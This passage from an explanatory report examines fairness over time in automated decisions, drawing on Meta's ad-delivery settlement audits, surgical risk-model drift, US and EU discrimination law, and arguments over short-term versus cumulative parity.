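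Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and postcode. It uses this information only in group totals, and it adds random noise to those totals to protect privacy. Unlike a fairness shield, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) only changes the odds of each decision, so it can't guarantee the result for any single ad.

### The targets and the reviewer's results

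The settlement therefore sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no higher than 5% or 10%. The targets apply to ads with at least 300 impressions and are stricter for ads with more than 1,000. They rose in three stages during 2023. For example, the race target at the 10% threshold for ads with at least 300 impressions rose from 69.7% in April to 80.1% by the end of the year.

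The consulting firm Guidehouse reviews Meta's figures every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, when Meta met every target:

| Characteristic and variance threshold | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
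| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results for race had improved since the last four months of 2023, when Guidehouse reported coverage of 81.3% and 58.8% for ads with at least 300 impressions. But about one ad in six was still above the 10% threshold for race in mid-2024.

Chance explains part of the difference between small and large ads. If each impression were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, about 7% of ads with 300 impressions would exceed the 5% threshold for sex, but almost no ads with 1,000 would.

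Guidehouse calculated exactly the same coverage as Meta, but it applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not its counts. Guidehouse also checked Meta's methods on an artificial dataset of ten million users and 10,000 ads. Its other tests suggest that missing data made little difference. When it treated every ad with seriously incomplete or inconsistent data as a failure, coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%.

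Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays its fees, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

### What the measure adds up and what it leaves out

In Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), the delivery ratio is cumulative within each ad, pooling all impressions since the ad started, while the eligible ratio uses a sliding 30-day window. Meta's reports contain a single set of totals for each ad. Since 2024, Meta has counted each ad in the period when it stops running, regardless of when it began, so a year-long ad may not appear in any report until it is over.

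These totals don't show the order in which people saw the ad. If a housing ad goes only to men in the first half of its run and only to women in the second, its final variance can be zero. But if someone rents the flat in the first few days, the women see the ad too late.

Like FABBOO, VRS can create an imbalance in the other direction when it corrects a cumulative ratio. Imana and colleagues found that VRS began to take effect only after a few hours. Suppose Black users account for 42% of eligible impressions but receive 60% of an ad's first 500 impressions. Their share of the next 1,000 would have to fall to 33% for the ad to finish at 42%.

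Coverage counts ads instead of pooling their impressions, so an ad that favours men can't cancel out one that favours women. But variance has no sign, so coverage doesn't show whether the same group gets the smaller share every time. If men and women each had half of the eligible impressions and every housing ad had 55% of its impressions go to men, every ad would have a variance of 5%. Meta would reach 100% coverage at both thresholds, although men would be seeing housing ads 22% more often than women, relative to all the ads they saw. A signed gap pooled across ads would reveal this pattern.

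Counting ads equally also gives little weight to the largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues calculated what could happen if a platform met its targets using only small ads. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. A platform could meet a coverage target of 81% without correcting any of these large ads. The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size as political ads do, and it isn't evidence that Meta has exempted large advertisers.

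Counting impressions can also hide differences in how many people of each sex see an ad. In another example from the same study, an ad reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, the variance is zero because each sex receives half the impressions.

The measure omits users whose sex or race is unknown, as well as ads with fewer than 300 impressions. It takes the advertiser's targeting as given, so it can't detect discrimination in the choice of the eligible audience. It also doesn't record whether anyone who saw an ad found a home.

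### What outside researchers found

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running pairs of identical ads, each for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and labelling one copy in each pair as a housing ad to activate VRS. The ads were for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label. The researchers showed the two copies to separate audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They ran 36 pairs, half to test for differences by race and half by sex.

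For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without VRS, so VRS had much less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that used VRS. This makes the test partly circular, since those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But they also estimated the audiences' make-up from the number of people on each list whom Meta had matched to accounts. This gave 43% Black and 57% white, almost the same as the 42% and 58% from the first method. The second estimate makes it much more likely that VRS moved delivery towards the eligible ratios.

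On average, though, the copies with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, which Meta would otherwise show disproportionately to Black women, the copy with VRS reached fewer people in *both* groups. This is *levelling down*, in which a system narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

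The researchers also split the $20 budget equally between four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did for the same money. Advertisers often don't know their audience's race or sex, but Meta could split the budget using the estimates it already makes for VRS.

Meta had also chosen to extend VRS to job and credit ads, although the settlement covered only housing. Imana and colleagues tried the hair-product ad under each label, three times each:

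| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

VRS brought delivery close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42% only when the ad carried the housing label. With the other labels, the variance stayed above 10%. The test was small and used only one ad, but the difference was large and consistent, which suggests that Meta applied a weaker version of the correction where no court had set a target.

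### Where the system stands in late 2026

Meta's obligation to run VRS and report the results was due to end with the settlement on June 27, 2026. In July 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described VRS as in use for housing, employment and credit ads, but it is unclear whether the system is still running.

The public record of compliance stops earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, lists five reports by the reviewer. The last covers May to August 2024, and Guidehouse revised it that December. In January 2026, the prosecutors' page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), was still dated January 24, 2025.

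### Fairness drift in surgical risk models

The longest relevant real-world data series comes from medicine, though it doesn't measure statistical parity. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations on US veterans between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured how well the models worked for Black and white patients, and for women and men, in every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

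The models were based on the structure of a risk calculator that surgeons have used for over ten years, but the researchers ran them only on past records, so no patient's treatment depended on them. The researchers use *fairness drift* to mean a change in the difference between groups in the quality of the predictions, such as their *accuracy* (how often the model is right) or *calibration* (whether complications occur as often as it predicts). A model can be equally accurate for women and men while classifying many more men as high-risk, so equal accuracy doesn't imply statistical parity.

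At the start, the models were more accurate for women than for men, by 12.5 percentage points for deaths, 9.6 for readmissions and 9.0 for pneumonia. All three gaps widened over the next ten years, but the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed for deaths and pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, it narrowed because the predictions became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. An auditor would have concluded that the pneumonia model was becoming less fair by accuracy but fairer by calibration.

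The results for race were mixed. In the readmission model, the differences between Black and white patients stayed fairly stable, even though overall accuracy fell. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both groups but faster for Black patients, and the gap grew. The 2013 model had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap apparently closed and then reopened in favor of white patients.

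Pooling the years would have hidden much of this change over time. In the pneumonia model, early quarters that favoured Black patients would have partly cancelled out later ones that favoured white patients. Pooling would also have hidden a steady trend. If a gap grew evenly from 9 to 15 points over ten years, the pooled figure would be about 12 points, which understates the gap for patients having surgery at the end.

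Pooling would have produced a composition effect too, because women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. Women's pooled accuracy would give more weight than men's to the later years, when the models were less accurate. But if that share rose steadily and the number of operations stayed the same each year, a 10-point drop in accuracy between the first and second halves of the decade would change the pooled gap by only about half a point.

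The quarterly figures have their own weakness because they rest on few deaths. About 3,700 women had surgery in an average quarter, and only about 1% of all patients died within 30 days, so each quarter contained fewer than 40 deaths among women. There would be a lot of uncertainty in a quarterly estimate of how many of those deaths the model predicted. Davis and colleagues partly addressed this by testing for trends across the whole period, which uses all the data without collapsing it into one number.

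Updating the models sometimes narrowed the accuracy gaps between groups and sometimes widened them. The researchers monitored calibration for all patients together and adjusted a model when its calibration deteriorated. They adjusted the model of deaths twice, the readmissions model six times and the pneumonia model four times. For readmissions, the updates brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to about its original size. For pneumonia, that gap had narrowed, but the updates widened it again because they improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the patients. They also failed to close the pneumonia model's new racial gap in accuracy. A bank that updated its lending model using only overall performance could likewise widen gaps between groups or fail to close them.

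### The missing record of live acceptance rates

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use real data to track groups' acceptance rates over time in a live hiring, lending or benefits system, including systems built on language models. Guidehouse's reports come closest, but they give the share of ads that met a threshold, not the rate at which each group saw them. Nobody has shown with public data how much short-term and cumulative parity differ in such a system.

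### What observation and simulation can each show

Observation can show where a system's behavior differs from its public description. A simulation of VRS based on Meta's statements would have applied the same correction to housing, job and credit ads. The researchers had to buy ads to discover that the results differed. Observation can also confirm that a theoretical risk is real. In 2024, Baumann and colleagues found in simulations that fairness rules for ads could cause levelling down, and Imana and colleagues later observed it on a live platform.

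Simulation is better than observation at separating causes, because a researcher can change one factor at a time. In the surgical records, the gaps changed over a decade in which patients, medical practice and record-keeping also changed. The paired ads did isolate the effect of VRS, but only for a day.

Simulation can also follow feedback over several years. Suppose women see few useful ads and start using Facebook less. Their share of eligible impressions then falls, and so does VRS's target for their share of each housing ad's impressions. The variance could stay at zero the whole time. A researcher could test several assumptions about how quickly women's use declines, but would need data from the platform to know which is realistic.

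## Which decisions and periods discrimination law compares

Courts have also had to choose between judging each step and judging the total, mostly in employment cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute, bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court has read it to cover *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral rule excludes a larger share of one group than of another.

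A gap in acceptance rates can support a disparate-impact claim but does not decide it. Such a claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The employee must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

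### A fair total does not excuse a discriminatory stage

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a promotion process with two stages. A state agency gave candidates for supervisor a written test, then chose among those who passed:

| Stage | White candidates | Black candidates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 25.4 points |
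| Promoted, among those who passed | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | −25.3 points |
| Promoted, among all candidates | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | −9.4 points |

Four Black employees who had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years failed the test and sued. The state made its promotions more than a year later, about a month before the trial. It argued that the "bottom line", which favoured Black candidates, was a complete defence.

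The Court rejected this by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so an employer can't justify discrimination against some Black employees by treating others well. The state could still defend the test by proving that it measured skills the job required. Justice Powell objected in dissent that the four employees had used group figures from the first stage to prove their claim, so they should have to accept the state's use of group figures for the whole process.

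The steps in *Teal* are stages of one selection process, and the same 48 Black candidates were counted in both the test results and the final outcome. In a decision stream, the steps are dates, and each date has different applicants. The majority's argument about individuals is still easy to apply, because pooling decisions across dates doesn't compensate anyone the bank refused.

But the Court in *Teal* was judging an identifiable practice, the test, rather than a period such as a week. If an employer uses one test all year, pooling the monthly results gives a better estimate of the test's effects. If the employer replaces the test in June, there are arguably two practices, and the logic of *Teal* suggests that good results from the second would not excuse the first. For an employer that uses software, the natural unit of comparison would be a version of the model, although the Court did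 not decide this point.

The majority did accept, however, that a racially balanced workforce can be relevant evidence in disputes about whether the employer *intended* to discriminate.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) makes it difficult to bring a claim when every step is fair and only the total is unequal, as with a composition effect. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery based their claim on the contrast between mostly non-white cannery workers and mostly white staff in other jobs. The Court required them to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. A plaintiff whose only evidence is a pooled gap would also have to identify such a practice, and might do so by showing, for instance, that the employer tightened its rules whenever women's applications peaked. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it kept the causation requirement but allowed a court to treat a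 whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis.

### Discrete acts and accumulated harm

The law also limits how far back an employee's claim can reach. Before suing under Title VII, an employee must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) within 180 or 300 days of the unlawful practice, depending on the state. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), a Black employee of the railway company Amtrak complained of separate discriminatory acts and of a racially hostile environment throughout his employment, and the Supreme Court applied the deadline differently to each complaint.

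A discrete act, such as a dismissal or a refusal to hire, has its own filing deadline. A hostile environment consists of repeated conduct over days or years, and a single incident may not be unlawful by itself. Friedman explains in *Continuing Violations After Morgan* that an employee can therefore sue over the whole pattern if at least one act of harassment falls within the filing period, but can't use such a claim to sue over discrete acts whose deadlines have passed.

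A lender's or employer's individual refusals look much more like discrete acts than a hostile environment. The filing period determines which decisions someone can sue over, but *Morgan* allows earlier acts as background evidence. A refusal from three years ago may be too old to sue over but still belong in the statistics that support a newer claim.

Pay is harder to classify, because one decision affects every later pay cheque. *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007) concerned Lilly Ledbetter, a factory supervisor whose raises had depended on performance evaluations for many years. By the end of 1997, she earned $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid man in the same job earned $4,286. She contacted the EEOC in March 1998 and retired that November.

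Ledbetter argued that every pay cheque was a new act of discrimination, and that the latest refusal of a raise was unlawful because it carried forward disparities from earlier years (Epstein Becker Green, *In Ledbetter, Supreme Court Limits Discriminatory Pay Claims*). The Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four and threw out the jury's award. Justice Alito wrote that "current effects alone cannot breathe life into prior, uncharged discrimination" (quoted in ABC News, *High Court Limits Sex Discrimination Claims*).

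The majority justified a short limit on the grounds that old disputes become harder to defend against. According to the summary of *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire and Rubber Company* by Oyez, a Supreme Court archive, the majority worried about claims over pay decisions made 20 years earlier. Justice Ginsburg dissented and invited Congress to correct the ruling.

Since the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, an unlawful practice occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory pay decision, when a person becomes subject to it, and each time the employer pays wages that result from it. Each affected pay cheque therefore restarts the time limit for filing a charge, although an employee can recover back pay for at most the two years before the filing.

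In *Ledbetter*, discrimination accumulated against one person, as in the National Research Council's account. The 2009 Act covers only pay and does not address adding up acceptance rates across different applicants.

The later case *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) comes closer to a decision stream. The city had tested applicants for firefighting jobs in 1995 and hired from the resulting list in several rounds over the next six years. The first discrimination charge was filed too late to challenge the city's adoption of a cut-off score, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that applicants could still challenge each later use of it for its disparate impact. An employer that keeps using a discriminatory model may therefore face a new claim at each round of hiring. The ruling concerns deadlines, so it doesn't settle whether the evidence should come from one round or from all of them.

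### The four-fifths ratio

The best-known US test for unequal acceptance rates comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC (1978) issued with three other agencies. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact, if it is less than four fifths of the highest rate for any group.

Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women. The ratio is

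$$\frac{22/100}{30/100} = 0.73,$$

which is below 0.8, so the result counts as evidence against the employer. The parity gap is 8 points. If the employer had hired 80 men and 72 women, the gap would still be 8 points, but the ratio would be 0.9 and the employer would pass.

The choice of period can change the result. Suppose the employer hires 60% of applicants in the first half of the year and 20% in the second, with the same rates for men and women. If 200 men and 100 women apply in the first half, and 100 men and 200 women in the second, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 1 in each half. But over the whole year, the employer hires 140 of 300 men and 100 of 300 women, a ratio of 0.71.

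Small samples make the ratio unreliable. If 50 men and 50 women apply to an employer that hires both with the same 30% probability, the employer will fail the test in one direction or the other almost half the time. With 500 applicants from each group, it will fail about 2% of the time. The test also misses real differences. If the true rates were 30% for men and 22.5% for women, an employer with 50 applicants from each group would avoid a finding against it more than 40% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that both kinds of error are common.

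Under the Guidelines, four fifths is a starting point. A ratio below it may not show adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above it may still show adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions have discouraged one group from applying. Such discouragement is a form of feedback that acceptance rates don't measure.

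When the figures indicate adverse impact but are based on too few people to be reliable, the agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from the same procedure's use elsewhere. The agencies' *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines give the example of an employer that hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The women's selection rate is 0.67 times the men's, but with only four hires, the agencies would want more information, such as selection rates over a longer period, before asking the employer to justify its procedure. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the women's selection rate would have been twice the men's.

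This is legal support for pooling over time, but only as a remedy for small numbers. The Guidelines don't specify how much longer the period should be, or how to handle a change in the employer's procedure during it. Under a separate part on record-keeping, employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year. If there have been too few selections to judge, they should keep collecting data until there are enough or the job has changed substantially.

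The Guidelines also contain a bottom-line policy, under which the agencies usually won't examine the components of a selection process if the total process shows no adverse impact. The majority in *Teal* pointed out that this policy governs the agencies' enforcement discretion and doesn't affect a rejected applicant's right to sue. *The Bottom Line Limitation to the Rule of Griggs v. Duke Power Company* argues that courts should also reject the bottom line in situations where most observers assumed it would still apply.

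### New York City's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a more regular check. An employer may use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace discretionary hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group, much as the Guidelines do. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

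The audit normally uses historical data from employers' actual use of the tool. It may combine data from several employers, so a composition effect can arise between employers as well as between dates. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain why. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

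The audit must take place annually, but the city's rules don't specify how many months of data it must cover. For example, an auditor could use decisions from January to December 2025 and finish in March 2026. The employer could then rely on that audit until March 2027, when some of the decisions would be more than two years old. The audit's figures would not reflect any fault that arose in the tool after December 2025.

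### Federal retreat from disparate impact since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, as JURIST reports in *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

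The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026 went further and called the Guidelines unconstitutional. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while employees would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than any external factor, caused the disparity. That would make a composition effect even harder to use as evidence.

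In the same opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel regards even neutral measures as intentional discrimination if an employer adopts them to change the racial balance. Under this view, a fairness shield that reverses decisions according to an applicant's group would be hard to defend. FABBOO closes a gap by using different cut-off scores for different groups, which the 1991 amendments already forbid in employment testing when the groups are defined by race or sex.

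The opinion is not a court ruling or legislation and binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that existing civil-rights law is one of the few tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. She chaired the EEOC when it issued *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explained how established rules apply to such systems.

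Federal agencies have begun withdrawing the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its own regulations effective July 31, 2026, with limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis's *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In October, the EEOC sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC also plans to drop the related record-keeping requirements, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. Without those records, an auditor could not compute either a short-term or a cumulative gap.

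Credit rules have moved in the same direction. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

### The EU rule on feedback

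Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. High-risk systems include many used to recruit people or assess their creditworthiness.

The provision clearly covers a lending model that retrains on its own past decisions. It is less clear whether it covers a fixed model whose refusals discourage women from applying. The Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, but it doesn't define bias as a parity gap or set a period for measuring it.

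These obligations were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, moves the date to December 2, 2027.

### A case that the texts leave open

Suppose an employer in New York uses a hiring tool that selects 30% of men and 20% of women in spring, then 20% of men and 30% of women in autumn. A thousand men and a thousand women apply in each season, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The four-fifths ratio is 0.67 in each season and 1 for the year. Both the annual check under the Guidelines and a Local Law 144 audit of the year's data would show equal selection rates for men and women.

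A woman rejected in spring could still file a charge within the deadline. If the spring version of the tool was a separate practice, the employer's hiring of other women in autumn would not cancel her claim. If the employer used the same tool all year, it could argue that the full year is the best measure of the tool's impact, and she could reply that the tool worked differently on the people who applied in spring. The cases and rules do not specify which period should prevail. The Meta settlement specified the periods for housing ads in advance, but general discrimination law has no equivalent.

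## Arguments over which measure should govern a deployed system

Because discrimination law rarely says which period counts, whoever operates or regulates a system has to choose one. Suppose a lender has accepted 600 of its first 1,000 male applicants and 400 of its first 1,000 female applicants. It expects another 1,000 of each and has money for 1,200 more loans. It could treat the new applicants equally, or it could use them to bring the cumulative gap to zero:

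| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap in that period | Gap since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 per group | 600 | 400 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Next 1,000, treated equally | 600 | 600 | 0 | 10 points |
| Next 1,000, with compensation | 500 | 700 | −20 points | 0 |

The choice depends partly on whom the measure should protect. Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* that rules about averages over time aim to treat groups fairly, but don't necessarily guarantee a fair comparison for the person who arrives on a particular day.

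### Equal treatment now

A supporter of short-term parity would treat the new applicants equally. A man who applies in the second period gained nothing from the loans to earlier men, so there is no reason to give him a worse chance than a woman who applies the same day. The law may also require equality at each step. Hu and Zhang cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 US law that bars lenders from letting characteristics such as race or religion influence a decision.

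The main objection to short-term parity is that equal treatment from now on can preserve an old imbalance forever. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a university that has assigned one lecturer 8.5 courses over four semesters and another only 3.5. If each now teaches 1.5 of the three courses available each semester, the five-course gap never closes. To close it within two semesters, the second lecturer has to teach all three courses in the next semester and 2.5 in the one after, which would seem unfair to anyone who looked only at those two semesters.

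Considering each round separately can also create an imbalance. Kumar and Yeoh imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who share a cake and a doughnut in every round. The cake is worth 0.2 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob, and the doughnut is worth 0.5 to either. An allocator that maximizes the worse-off person's benefit in each round gives Alice the doughnut every time, because Bob gets more from the cake than she does. After ten rounds Alice has 5 units and Bob has 3. An allocator that takes past rounds into account could give Alice the doughnut in only six of the ten rounds, leaving each with 3.8.

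In both examples, though, the same people come back, so the overworked lecturer can have a lighter semester and Bob can have the doughnut tomorrow. Most of a lender's applicants apply only once, so a supporter of short-term parity can reply that the lender should repair old refusals separately from its new decisions. It could reopen the 600 applications it refused from women and make offers to the 200 it would have accepted at the men's rate. This would close the cumulative gap without disadvantaging any later applicant. It won't always be possible, because a woman may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms by then, or an employer may have filled the job.

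### Why the record might count

The argument for full memory is that harm outlasts the step in which it happened. Alamdari and colleagues give an example in which country A receives 20,000 vaccine doses a month for two months before country B receives the same. The example shows both the strength of this argument and its limits.

After two months A has 40,000 doses and B has none. If the planner then ignored the past and split the remaining 40,000 doses equally, A would finish with 60,000 and B with 20,000. Almost nobody would call that fair, so the planner needs to take the first two months into account. But equal totals after four months are not enough either, because Alamdari and colleagues treat early access to vaccines as a stand-in for better health, and people in B who fell ill while they waited gain little from a later shipment. A planner using cumulative parity should therefore keep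 the whole record and check it often. The COVAX programme, which distributed Covid vaccines internationally, took a similar approach. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took account of past deliveries.

Full memory can also overcompensate. In Kumar and Yeoh's other example, Alice is alone for ten rounds before Bob joins. If each round has one item, worth the same to either of them, an allocator designed to equalize totals will give Bob the next ten items in a row, although Alice took nothing from him.

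A defender of cumulative measures can reply that the allocator should compare rates per round of participation instead of totals, but the allocator would still favor Bob in the later rounds. Over the next ten rounds, it comes closest to equal rates by giving Bob seven of the ten items and Alice three. Bob's rate is then 70%, and Alice's is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Bob gets more than half because Alice's first ten rounds, when she had no competition, raise her average. To remove this composition effect, the allocator would have to count only the rounds in which both took part.

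### When the compensation goes to other people

The lender's case is harder for cumulative parity than either of these, because the people who gain from the compensation are not the people who lost. Suppose the lender ranks applicants by credit score, men and women have the same range of scores, and the lender accepts people from the top down until it reaches its chosen rate for each sex. These are its decisions:

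| Rank by credit score | Man, first period | Woman, first period | Man, second period | Woman, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 40% to 50% | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| 50% to 60% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| 60% to 70% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Bottom 30% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The victims of the first period are the 200 women who ranked between 40% and 60%, and they get nothing unless they apply again. Compared with equal treatment in the second period, the compensation moves loans from 100 men who ranked between 50% and 60% to 100 women who ranked between 60% and 70%. Those men would have got loans had they applied in the first period. The women would have been refused then, but so would men with the same scores, so their loans don't correct anything the lender did to women like them.

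One reply is that discrimination harms women as a group. If the lender finances fewer businesses owned by women, other women may have fewer employers, customers or investors who would support them. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from the system in question, and the harm wouldn't necessarily fall on the women who apply next. Another reply is that lenders often treat identical applicants differently depending on when they apply, for example when interest rates rise. But a change in interest rates affects the cost of the new loan, whereas the compensating lender refuses a man because of loans it made to other men.

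These replies give the lender a good reason to track the cumulative gap, investigate it and invite refused applicants to reapply. They give much weaker support for applying different thresholds to people who had no part in the earlier decisions.

### Consistency from one applicant to the next

The complaint about dates has a theory of its own. *Individual fairness*, a principle that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar treatment for similar individuals. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, extend it to decisions over time in two ways:

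- *Fairness-across-time* requires similar people to receive similar decisions whenever they apply.
- *Fairness-in-hindsight* compares each person only with similar people who applied earlier, and requires the new decision to be approximately as good as theirs or better. Decisions can become more generous but not harsher.

Suppose two similar people apply for loans, and the later applicant receives a much larger amount. This violates fairness-across-time but not fairness-in-hindsight, because when the bank decided on the first person's loan, no similar earlier applicant had received more. Gupta and Kamble compare fairness-in-hindsight to legal precedent, which binds later cases but seldom leads courts to reopen earlier ones.

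Gupta and Kamble prefer the one-sided rule because it lets a lender adjust its decisions as it learns. A bank entering a new market, for example, might see only its applicants' ages and not yet know whether young people default more or less often than older ones. If it must treat everybody alike across time, it has to lend every later 18-year-old the same amount as the first. They prove that, outside trivial cases, the bank's total loss from early mistakes then grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Under the one-sided rule, the bank can start with small loans to everyone and raise them for the right people once it has learned who repays. In a wide range of settings, the average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero. However, few people default on small loans, so the bank learns slowly.

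Salem and colleagues generalise the one-sided rule to other standards of comparison and find that following it can add little loss. For two groups, and under assumptions about the shape of the loss function, their algorithm's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, which is the best achievable rate even without the fairness rule. Both papers study decisions about amounts, such as prices or loan sizes, so the results don't automatically apply to a lender that can only accept or refuse applications.

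The compensating lender violates fairness-across-time for both sexes. What fairness-in-hindsight permits depends on whether a man and a woman with the same score count as similar. If they do, once the lender accepts a woman who ranks at 65%, it must also accept later men with her score, so it can't confine the compensation to women. If the rule compares men only with men and women only with women, the lender may raise the women's rate but can't lower the men's. It would then have to accept 60% of men and 80% of women to reach cumulative parity, which takes 1,400 loans instead of 1,200.

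A bank would want to lend more strictly in a recession, but fairness-in-hindsight would forbid this unless economic conditions counted as a relevant difference between applicants. The problem does not arise in Gupta and Kamble's model, where the risk of lending a given amount to a given type of person never changes.

### Equality over whole lives or at each moment

Philosophers had a similar dispute decades before anyone measured fairness in data streams. Egalitarians usually held that justice requires comparing people's complete lives, so two people can be equals even if they are unequal at every moment. Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in a 1989 article on equality and time.

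Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, gives three reasons for the whole-lives view. People who work harder or choose better may deserve more, and their effort shows only over a long period. A person is the same person throughout life, so later gains can offset earlier losses. And it would be hard to choose a shorter period without being arbitrary.

The best-known counterexample is a society in which two castes change places every twenty years. Their members' lives therefore come out equal, but one caste is always subjugating the other. Cass agrees with the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure that equal totals don't justify this, and adds that some losses can't be made up for later. Suppose a person's freedom to run their own life is scored from 0 to 5, where 0 means they lack even the basic conditions for it. A life that scores 2 in its first half and 3 in its second has the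 same total as one that scores 5 and then 0, but extra freedom in youth doesn't seem to make up for having none in old age. Several philosophers therefore combine equality over whole lives with a minimum that everyone must have at every stage.

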